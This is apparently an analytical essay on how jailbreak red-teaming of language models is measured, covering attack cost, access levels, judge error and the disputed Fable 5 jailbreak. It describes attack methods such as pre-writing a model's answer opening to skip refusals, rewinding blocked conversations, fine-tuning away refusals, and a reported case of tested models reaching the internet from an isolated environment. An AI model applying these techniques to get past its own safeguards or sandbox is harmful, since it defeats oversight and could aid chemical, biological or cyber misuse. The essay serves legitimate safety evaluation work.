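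This correction is questionable, because someone who draws candidates at random finds a working one just as quickly whether or not the working ones resemble each other. The correction may therefore make the first jailbreak seem harder to find than it is. Similarity among the working candidates does affect how easily the developer could fix the problem, because one patch might stop all ten.

When random search finds nothing, the sum of the chances is close to zero and the estimated cost becomes infinite. Timm and colleagues then replace the sum with 3, by the same reasoning as the 3/*n* limit. With 1,000 candidates, an attacker would have to go through at least about 333 per success. This gives the lower bound of about $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Random search also found nothing for biology on Grok and Gemini, so the bound is the same there and can't be used to rank these models.

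The bound concerns the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If the average were exactly $14,200 and each candidate had the same chance of working, about one attacker in ten would succeed after spending $1,500 or less. FAR.AI's interpretation of the bound as the least an attacker would have to spend, if a universal jailbreak exists, is therefore slightly too strong. The bound also depends on the confidence level, and raising that from 95% to 99% would lower the bound to about $9,200.

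Other assumptions change the dollar figures without changing the order of the models. Grok's median cost ranges from $122 to $925 and Gemini's from $285 to $3,300, depending on the size of the first screen. The cost also rises roughly in proportion to the length of the final test, which varies from 21 to 441 requests under the settings FAR.AI tried. Oddly, a stricter definition of "universal" lowers the estimated cost, because the statistical test then needs fewer requests. The estimates are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would pay.

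These cost figures also include only the price of queries. An attacker without FAR.AI's software would have to build something similar, and might lose accounts in the process. But a skilled person who adapts to the target could spend far less than the bound suggests. UK AISI's quick jailbreak of Fable 5 for single questions suggests this is possible, although the institute did not show that the jailbreak met FAR.AI's definition of universal.

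### How far budget can replace skill

When success is rare and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on the chance per try multiplied by the number of tries (*p* × *k*), so more tries can make up for a lower chance per try. A better technique can also greatly reduce the number of tries needed. When Hughes and colleagues combined their attack with another known technique, the number of tries needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by a factor of about 22, from 6,000 to 274.

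Making more attempts with a weaker model is sometimes better than making fewer with a stronger one. Jones and colleagues compared two language models as writers of attack prompts, one better and one cheaper. In one example, the better model's results improved faster with each extra prompt, but the cheaper model could write ten times as many prompts for the same money, and it found a more dangerous one. It was hard to predict which use of the money would be better. The researchers' forecasts were right in 63% of 223 comparisons, while always choosing the option that won more often would have been right in 54%.

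Allowing more attempts can also change which attack works best. Feng and colleagues tested a specially trained attack and the simple method from the Best-of-N work on GPT-4.1-mini. The trained attack did better with one try per request, but the simple method was ahead by 15 tries. After 1,000 tries, the simple method had succeeded on 93% of the requests and the trained attack on 75%. A red team that compared them on a single try would have picked the less effective method for an attacker who keeps trying.

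No number of attempts helps if none of the attacker's ideas can work on the target. Repeating a weak approach may also add little, even if some attempts succeed. In Franco's tests, adaptive attacks usually succeeded within the first one or two rounds of revision. Further rounds added few successes, so an attacker at that point needs a different idea.

An attacker who makes up for less skill with more attempts also needs a way to make them quickly. If a novice needs 100,000 tries and an expert needs 2,000, and each takes a minute by hand, the expert will finish in about 33 hours and the novice in nearly 1,700. The novice can realistically catch up only by using software to send the requests, and only if the developer doesn't close the account first.

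## Experiments on access

Access includes whether a tester can send requests by software, whether the developer closes the tester's accounts, and what the tester can see of the safeguards and change in the model. A developer can grant or withdraw access in an afternoon, unlike skill, so the effect of access should be easier to measure, but few researchers have varied access while keeping the attackers the same.

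### From a chat window to the weights

| Level of access | What it adds for the tester |
|---|---|
| Chat window | Typing requests and reading answers by hand, with all the product's safeguards in place |
| Programming interface (API) | Sending thousands of requests by software, and often writing the model's standing instructions |
| Rewinding | Returning to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, instead of starting again |
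| Control over parts of the input and output | Fixing text that ordinary users can't touch, such as the opening of the model's answer |
| Sight of reasoning or classifier decisions | Learning which safeguard blocked a request and how narrowly |
| Safeguards switched off one at a time | Studying each layer separately and finding out which one stops an attack |
| Helpful-only model | Seeing what the model can do without refusals, which gives a standard for judging jailbroken answers |
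| Fine-tuning | Training the model on new examples, which can weaken its refusals |
| Weights | Running, studying and changing a private copy, with no monitoring or account bans |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes levels of access using terms from software testing. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access and gives some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to its words. The paper adds two terms of its own. With "de facto white-box" access, a tester can run any process on the model but can't copy its weights. "Outside-the-box" access is access to documents, training data and the results of the developer's own tests.

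Testers don't always gain these levels of access in order. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has the weights but may know nothing about how the developer tested it. A government team may see a closed model's classifier scores and design documents without having the weights. In the June tests of Fable 5, the bounty participants couldn't use an API or rewind, while Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind.

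Rewinding a conversation can save a lot of work on long tasks. Suppose a task takes *m* exchanges and the safeguards let each one through with probability *p*. A tester who has to start again after every block needs *m* successes in a row, which takes (1 − *pᵐ*)/((1 − *p*)*pᵐ*) exchanges on average. A tester who can rewind to just before the block needs only *m*/*p* on average. For ten exchanges that each pass half the time, the averages are 2,046 and 20. If each passes 90% of the time, they are about 19 and 11, so rewinding helps most against strict safeguards. It helps less if a classifier judges the whole conversation, because the earlier exchanges still count against the tester.

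Attacking safeguards separately saves effort in a similar way. If one candidate in 100 gets past the model's refusals and, independently, one in 100 gets past a classifier, about one in 10,000 gets past both. A tester who can switch off either layer might find an attack that works on each in about 200 tries total, though the two attacks may not work when combined.

### One permission on Kimi K3.1 Pro

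FAR.AI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced in October 2026, was much easier to jailbreak when testers controlled part of its output. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when the testers wrote the opening of its answer themselves. They used the same short text every time, and it worked in every threat domain they tested.

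A language model continues the text it already has, and when it refuses, it usually does so in its first few words. If someone else writes those words, the model is past the point where it would normally refuse. A separate classifier that reads the finished answer could still block the answer.

Access doesn't account for all of the 99-point jump, however. The 0.3% was measured with plain requests, so the jump reflects the addition of both an attack and a permission. A jailbreak that used only ordinary prompts might have done nearly as well. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Struppek and colleagues did just as well with a public jailbreak that needed only the user's prompt as with an attack that needed control of the answer's opening. To measure how much the permission helped on Kimi, FAR.AI would have to compare the best attack that uses it with the best attack that doesn't, after equal hours of work on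 each.

One fixed text worked on almost every request, so only the person who wrote it needed any skill. Others needed just a copy of the text and an interface that accepted it.

Developers of closed models can refuse to let users write the opening of the model's answer. Moonshot could also block this on its own service, but anyone who runs the weights on their own computers could still do it, because they control all of the model's input.

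### What prompts miss

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the tester no longer has to work around its refusals. FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025) found that fine-tuning could make GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a DeepSeek model comply with harmful requests. All four models are now old. The first three were closed models, but their developers offered fine-tuning as a service, so customers could weaken the refusals without access to the weights.

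In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much testers miss if they use only prompts. They applied eight "unlearning" methods to a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to suppress its knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved eight versions from each method and added one that other researchers had released, for a total of 65 models.

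They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks. Five were input attacks, which add text to the prompt, and six were tampering attacks, which change the model's weights or the internal signals it computes while reading. Each attack had to work for any question, so that a success meant the model had regained its knowledge and hadn't just been forced to give one particular answer.

The table gives the share of multiple-choice biology questions that each method's best version answered correctly. The original model scored 70%, and guessing would score about 25%.

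| Unlearning method | Before attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |

The best input attack raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points on average across these six methods, and the best tampering attack raised it by 36.5. The table leaves out two methods that damaged the model so badly that it often struggled to write fluently. One of these, TAR, resisted tampering much better than the rest, but the damage left the model with little practical use.

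A red team with only prompts would also have ranked the methods differently from one that could tamper with the model. RR looks strongest of the six against input attacks but comes fifth against tampering, while RMU rises from fourth to first. A developer who tested only with prompts before publishing the weights could easily have chosen the wrong method.

The fine-tuning attacks also needed little training, at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step restored more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Some of the training examples were biology papers, so the model might have relearned the material instead of recovering it. But one step on 64 examples is probably too little to teach a whole subject, which suggests that most of the knowledge had stayed in the model.

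### Can tampering predict jailbreaks?

Most users of a closed model can't tamper with it, so tampering results matter for closed models only if they predict what prompts can do. Che and colleagues compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best of five input attacks on each of 65 models. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of them.

The study also included a private attack from UK AISI that the researchers who trained the defences knew nothing about. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models, but the private attack did better on the other five. A tampering test therefore usually overestimates what an attacker can achieve with prompts, which is safer than underestimating it, but it doesn't guarantee an upper limit. Most of the 65 models were also made with the same eight methods and saved at different stages of training, so they provide less evidence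 than 65 independent models would.

An overestimate can be too large to be useful. For RR, tampering brought accuracy to 66%, while the best prompt brought it to 28%. If nearly every model fails a tampering test, a developer can't use the test to judge which closed model is safer to release. Che and colleagues found that tampering results only modestly improved predictions of the worst input attack. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the predictors could include tampering attacks.

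Weak prompts may also explain part of the gap between prompting and tampering. The input attacks used only one turn. In earlier tests by Scale AI, people using a chat interface broke a model defended with RR far more often than automated single-turn attacks did. Those tests measured compliance with harmful requests, not lost knowledge, so the result doesn't apply directly here. Still, a skilled person using a chat interface might have uncovered some of what only tampering revealed.

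Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine existing versions of the same Llama model, most of which other developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation between how well the two worked. All the results come from one small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

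### Why open weights leave little need for skill

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, one capable person can remove its refusals and share the modified copy, which others can then use without jailbreaking it. The skill that separates good red teams from bad ones on closed models hardly matters in this case. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), from the US Military Academy at West Point, discusses terrorist misuse of these modified models, which are called "abliterated" models.

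Open weights also remove the developer's other protections. Nobody monitors a private copy or closes its user's account, and it runs without the classifiers that protect the developer's own service unless the user installs some. Struppek and colleagues point out that developers can't patch copies already downloaded, so a jailbreak for an open model can keep working indefinitely. This fits the experience of UK AISI's red team, which Davies says has seen much less progress in safeguards where attackers can manipulate the weights directly than on closed models.

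The remaining protection depends mostly on what the model can do. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, published a joint evaluation by CAISI and UK AISI of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. The model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. But in a simulated attack on a company network, it reached only step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5. The model's limited ability was a bigger obstacle to an attacker than its safeguards.

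Moonshot said it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). For an open model, this is more sensible than relying on refusals, if the reduction lasts. But Che and colleagues found that a few steps of fine-tuning restored most of the biology knowledge that developers might have thought was gone. Leaving material out of the training data should be harder to undo.

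Skill matters again if an attacker wants to make an open model more capable than it was at release. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them adversarially to see how dangerous someone could make them. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that OpenAI asked outside experts to review this work rather than repeat it because few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure and expertise to do so. So while many people can remove a model's refusals, probably few can add dangerous abilities. Running a very large model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro with its roughly three trillion parameters, also takes expensive hardware.

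### What government testers received

Closed-model developers have given government red teams far more access than the public gets. OpenAI and Anthropic each described this access in a post on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's post lists what UK AISI received for its tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards, and Anthropic's covers both UK AISI and CAISI.

| Kind of access | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
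| Unreleased safeguards | Prototypes | Prototypes, including several early classifiers |
| Models with fewer protections | Helpful-only models, with some safeguards switched off selectively | A range from unprotected models to fully protected ones |
| Sight of safeguard decisions | The reasoning of its monitoring models | Classifier scores in real time |
| Documents | Internal policy on biological misuse | Safeguard designs, known vulnerabilities, and detailed policy with specific prohibited requests |
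| Account bans | Switched off | Not stated |

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says this access led to more sophisticated discoveries. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger and stronger defences. The documents let them focus on promising areas, and the classifier scores showed whether a change to an attack had helped, even when the classifier still blocked it.

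The government testers found a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because patching that one attack would have left the underlying weakness in place. They also built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic says public bounties, by contrast, produce many varied reports but are less suited to finding subtle weaknesses that require deep technical knowledge.

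OpenAI similarly says that the access made red teaming more efficient and exposed failures that would have been much harder for an outsider to find. Its engineers built custom configurations in response to what the institute found. Testing the whole product was especially useful because it revealed settings that allowed malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, learned how the system's parts worked together, and used that knowledge when it attacked the released version.

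UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls the in-depth access necessary for its work. This is plausible, but none of these accounts compares the same team with and without that access. The testers were highly skilled, worked for months and talked to the developers' engineers constantly, so they might have found many of the same weaknesses with ordinary accounts. Some of the attacks Anthropic lists relied on disguising harmful requests, which outsiders also try.

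*The Attacker Moves Second*, which retested published defences, provides better evidence, although from a different setting. An automated search clearly did better when given full details of one defence, but it was already doing well without them.

Developers have continued to grant special access since 2025, but only at their discretion, as the reported refusals of September 2026 show. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the US to get access for safety testing, according to The Star. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement.

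Access can also limit what testers publish. OpenAI's private assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. The contract excerpts in its post on external testing treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI pays assessors regardless of their findings, which removes one source of bias. But the teams with the deepest access may still be less free to publish what they found than people using a chat window, who can post a jailbreak the same day.

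### The argument for deeper audits

Casper and colleagues argued in early 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. As far as was publicly known, outside auditors of the leading closed systems mostly had only black-box access at the time.

One argument for giving auditors white-box access is that a model accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to search. With only black-box access, auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and they can easily miss a rare failure. They also can't examine an input filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers on those cases and leave the flaw in place. White-box access gives auditors other ways to find problems, such as checking whether the model's internal signals contain a particular piece of information.

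They also argue that white-box attacks are stronger, even for testing a product that the public can use only through a chat window. An attacker with access to the model's internals can calculate which changes to an input would help most, while an attacker without it has to use trial and error. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed models, were first developed as white-box attacks on open models.

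The case for attacks that use a model's internals is weaker for language models than for image models. A program can adjust a pixel by a tiny amount but can't do the same to a word, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. Microsoft's red team later found that basic techniques often worked as well as these attacks. The case for fine-tuning is stronger, because Che and colleagues used it to recover a lot of knowledge that prompts had failed to recover.

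Giving auditors white-box access creates a risk that the model's weights will leak. The developer would then lose trade secrets, and the public may face a model with no effective safeguards. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection. Auditors could run white-box tests through an interface that never releases the weights, perhaps after developing the tests on a mock model. They could work at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and laws could also bind them, as they bind financial auditors.

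These answers are reasonable but incomplete. The researchers admit that nobody has yet worked out how to build an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure, and that some internal data could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. They also argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors for some kinds of knowledge, because rival companies regularly try to hire them.

Outside testing has since caused a different security problem. OpenAI reports that UK AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 during evaluations of OpenAI models. The institute stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour. The next day, the testing company Irregular reported that OpenAI models had reached the public internet from a test environment that should have been isolated. Auditors who test powerful models therefore need secure facilities, even if they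 have no access to the weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Auditors can easily repeat their queries, the same approach works whatever is inside the system, and the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. Black-box access also carries fewer risks. The paper doesn't claim that black-box access is always enough, and it discusses when auditors need more. Its disagreement with Casper and colleagues is therefore smaller than it seems, and is mostly about how often a deeper audit is worthwhile.

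Real attackers of closed models don't have this access, so a jailbreak that depends on it may exaggerate the danger. OpenAI raises this objection about UK AISI's tests. The objection is good if an attacker needs the access to use the jailbreak, but weak if the access only helped someone find it. For example, a tester may need classifier scores to develop an attack that anyone could then type into a chat window. If that attack leaked, or an outsider found it by luck, it would work without the scores.

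### Generous access and realistic access

Giving testers generous access is a quick way to estimate the worst case. If a team that has prototypes and classifier scores and faces no account bans needs seven hours to break a system, outsiders who are no more skilled should on average need at least as long. A more inventive or luckier outsider could still be faster.

Tests with realistic access estimate what an outsider can do now, including the effect of monitoring and bans. This matters because an attack can work technically but still be impractical, as OpenAI expects is the case for the late universal attacks on its biological safeguards. But the estimate goes out of date when the developer adds a permission to its interface or someone publishes details of the safeguards.

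The two kinds of test also provide different amounts of evidence. Suppose a team with an ordinary account would break a risky system 30% of the time and an acceptable one 5% of the time, and generous access multiplies its odds of success against each by 20. With generous access, it would break the risky system about 90% of the time and the acceptable one about 51%. Kaur's formula for the evidence from a failure has a counterpart for successes. A success provides log₂(*q*₁/*q*₀) bits of evidence that the system is risky, where *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the team's chances of breaking the risky and the acceptable system.

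| Access | Evidence from a failure | Evidence from a success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | 0.4 bits | 2.6 bits |
| Generous access | 2.2 bits | 0.8 bits |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever access multiplies the odds by the same factor against both systems. A failed attack is more reassuring, and a successful one less worrying, if the team had generous access rather than an ordinary account. Readers can't apply this unless the testers disclose their access, and Casper and colleagues consider that disclosure essential for interpreting any audit.

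One team can provide both measurements if it starts with an ordinary account and gets the extra access later. The opposite order would fail because the testers would begin the realistic test already knowing how the safeguards work.

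## What counts as a successful jailbreak

Two teams with equal skill, access and time can report opposite results if they count successes differently. In June 2026, a dispute over whether researchers had jailbroken Claude Fable 5 led to a US government order, and Anthropic withdrew the model for almost three weeks.

### When two success rates measure the same thing

Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack success rates to survival rates in a drug trial. Suppose 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the standard one. The new drug may still be no better if the researchers counted its survivors after two years and the standard drug's after three. Adding patients wouldn't help, because the two rates would still estimate survival over different periods.

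Two ASRs with the same requests, attack conditions and rule for success still estimate different things if the testers used different methods to combine several tries into one result. Either ASR will be inaccurate if its test requests are not really harmful or its judge makes mistakes.

The paper's main example compares two attacks on a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. The inventors of a method that varies the model's sampling settings reported an ASR of 89%, against 31% for an established method. But they collected 392 answers per request with their own method (eight at each of 49 settings) and used a scoring model to pick the most harmful, while they collected only one answer per request with the established method.

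If all requests were equally hard, a success rate of 0.56% per answer would produce an 89% success rate over 392 tries. The real rate per answer was higher, at about 20% for most settings when Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on Llama 2 models. If the two experiments are comparable, the new method did worse than its rival on single answers. It may still be better for an attacker who can easily collect hundreds of answers, but the published comparison doesn't show that either. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would give the rival 392 tries too.

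Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in a study of 17 jailbreaks, in which each jailbreak was tried about 50 times but the plain request only once. On a smaller Llama 2 model, the best jailbreak had an attack success rate of 88%, and most were below 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times with the model's randomness turned up, they got 83%. Their judge was slightly different from the study's, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the 17 jailbreaks probably did worse than repeating the plain request.

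The 160 "harmful" requests in that study were also a problem. One was for tips on using adult dating apps, and the models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests without any jailbreak. In the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one request in ten clearly violated OpenAI's policy. A red team that used such requests could report dozens of successes on a model that a stricter team had found secure.

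### Judges, thresholds and useful answers

Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected result is then

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a judge is 80% accurate on each of two equally vulnerable systems. The error rates below follow from their figures.

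| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes that the judge recognises | 76% | 90% |
| Failures that the judge counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured ASR | 46% | 60% |

System B looks much weaker only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers. In practice, two judges often misclassified a safe style of response from Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, as harmful compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Attacks that add strings of nonsense to a request may also produce made-up answers that a judge wrongly counts as successes.

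A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 50% for both systems. But the tester needs separate error rates for each target and each type of attack, which researchers rarely publish.

Judge errors matter even more when a study has a pass mark. FAR.AI set a 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak, but its automated judge missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. If the judge missed the same share of every jailbreak's successes and raised no false alarms, a jailbreak would have to work on more than 98% of requests to pass. One that worked on 90% would score 69% and fail. The miss rate probably varied between jailbreaks, since 77% of the red-teamer's candidates passed against Grok 4.5 and so many are unlikely to have worked almost every time. Even so, a team with a more accurate judge could find universal jailbreaks where FAR.AI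 found none.

Whether a jailbreak counts as successful can also depend on answer quality. Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to answer 80 of 100 biology questions, but only 40 answers are correct, while an unprotected version of the model would get 85 right. A team that counts compliance and uses a 75% threshold would report a universal jailbreak, but UK AISI would not, because it requires accuracy close to that of an unprotected model. A second jailbreak that gets only 70 answers, all correct, would fail the 75% test, although most attackers would prefer it.

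### Pliny's claim

Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, a hacker known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it. SecurityWeek reports that Pliny used several AI agents together and said the agents had obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted screenshots and what were supposedly the model's standing instructions.

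Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak. It told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons or a sophisticated cyberattack. In its view, Pliny had only persuaded the model to drop its conversational refusals, and the separate classifiers still worked. Anthropic also said that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers and that the others contained only public information.

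Anthropic can check its logs to see which model wrote the answers. Pliny could easily have been mistaken, because the system passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Whether getting past refusals counts as a jailbreak depends on the definition, and Anthropic's soon became broader. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 June, defines jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and it lists refusal training among those safeguards. It classes every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far as "minor", meaning that it unlocks behaviour the classifiers block only as a precaution. If that includes Pliny's, Anthropic reclassified the same evidence from no jailbreak to a minor one within three weeks.

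Anthropic also said in that post that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Screenshots can't establish one, so a convincing claim would need records showing that Fable 5 itself wrote the answers, a set of requests chosen in advance, the share of those requests that succeeded with a single technique, and an expert's assessment of whether the answers were useful.

0DIN, a company that pays for reports of AI vulnerabilities, counted 11 working jailbreaks on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Before release, Anthropic's unnamed partner had tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 and found that none worked. The results may differ because 0DIN tried more attacks, asked about other subjects or used a looser rule for what counts as a success. If 0DIN used the same attacks and the same rule on all three models, the fall from 130 to 11 is better evidence about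 the safeguards than any single count. But the real drop may be smaller, because 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before it had finished testing.

### The Amazon report and the export controls

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials on the evening of 11 June about a jailbreak its researchers had found, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, available only to selected partners. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

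Anthropic sent a copy of the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, who describes it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave three Anthropic models some open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and some new code with vulnerabilities planted in it. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied with a more ordinary maintenance request. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches. Moussouris considers this normal defensive work, not a bypass of the safeguards.

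In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with Amazon's concerns described them differently. They said the main issue was "proofs of concept", pieces of code that show how someone could exploit a vulnerability. Security teams use these to understand and fix problems, but attackers can use them too.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June, mentions only a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities. In a post on 30 June, the company acknowledged that Fable 5 also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. By then Anthropic had tested other models on the same material and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

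This is good evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new, but much weaker evidence about how far the technique could go. When vulnerabilities are this easy to find, a jailbreak that removes all the safeguards and one that removes almost none can produce the same answers. It would be more useful to test the technique on vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't, but neither Anthropic nor Moussouris reports such a test. Anthropic also doesn't state how many tries or hints it gave the other models.

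In its July post on what the classifiers should block, Anthropic lists exploit development as a high-risk use and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. So the safeguards arguably failed in this one case by letting the model write exploit code, even though the result was harmless. Amazon's researchers succeeded if a jailbreak only has to get the model to do something its safeguards should prevent, but not if it must also make an attacker more dangerous.

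This difference explains how informed people could give conflicting accounts of the same events. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on creating cyberattacks had been "bypassed within days". CyberScoop reported in *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* that outside researchers had found no way past the safeguards around hacking.

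### The government's case and the experts' reply

Officials made a much stronger claim than Moussouris's account supports. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they said Amazon and five other companies had found a way to use the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in its response. A source close to the company said officials gave Anthropic no details at first and that it never refused to fix anything. Just Security noted at the time that the government had published neither the export control order nor its reasons, so outsiders couldn't check the claim.

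The government may also have been considering who might obtain the models, a concern described in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. An official had earlier told Axios that other companies' models were not a threat because they did not surpass Mythos.

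On this view, a small gap in a very capable model's safeguards could be less acceptable than a large gap in a weaker model's. That is reasonable, but officials would still have to show that the gap gave access to the more capable model's dangerous abilities. If Fable 5 did only what Haiku 4.5 could do, Amazon's finding didn't show such access.

Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls. They argued that Anthropic's models were very good at finding flaws but not uniquely good. They know the field, but their letter does not independently verify Amazon's results, because Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the report. She had read it, but Anthropic chose her as a reader. She says the company was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted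 by Willison (2026).

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to approve Fable 5, although other agencies had judged it safe to return. The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

The model came back with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also reports. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did find the old safeguards that strong, it is harder to believe that six companies had unlocked the model's full abilities in three days.

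The new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging. Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the fix slows defensive work while attackers can use other models. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a model nobody can jailbreak is unattainable in practice. A government that acts on every jailbreak would therefore have to act against every leading model, so it needs a way to decide which jailbreaks are serious.

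### A scale for severity

Anthropic is drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic proposes to score every jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
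|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets or types of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret |

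The grader adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores would be. The grader may later raise the level but not lower it.

Capability gain concerns expertise in the harmful domain, here hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise with language models. A jailbreak that anyone can paste into a chat window may produce a hundred reported vulnerabilities, only a few of them real. It scores high on ease but lower on capability gain, because the attacker needs hacking expertise to pick out the real ones. A technique that takes a specialist days to operate but produces a working exploit for an important system would score high on capability gain but lower on ease.

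The scale measures how dangerous a jailbreak is. It would be a misleading measure of a red team's skill, because two of the four scores are lower for jailbreaks that take more skill to find or use. A team that spends months developing a difficult attack could get a lower rating than an amateur who posts an easy one.

Ratings also go out of date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it just before then would have scored high because no other tool could, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Similarly, a serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could drop to CJS-0 once freely available models had the same abilities. Two teams could then report the same behaviour a year apart and correctly rate it differently.

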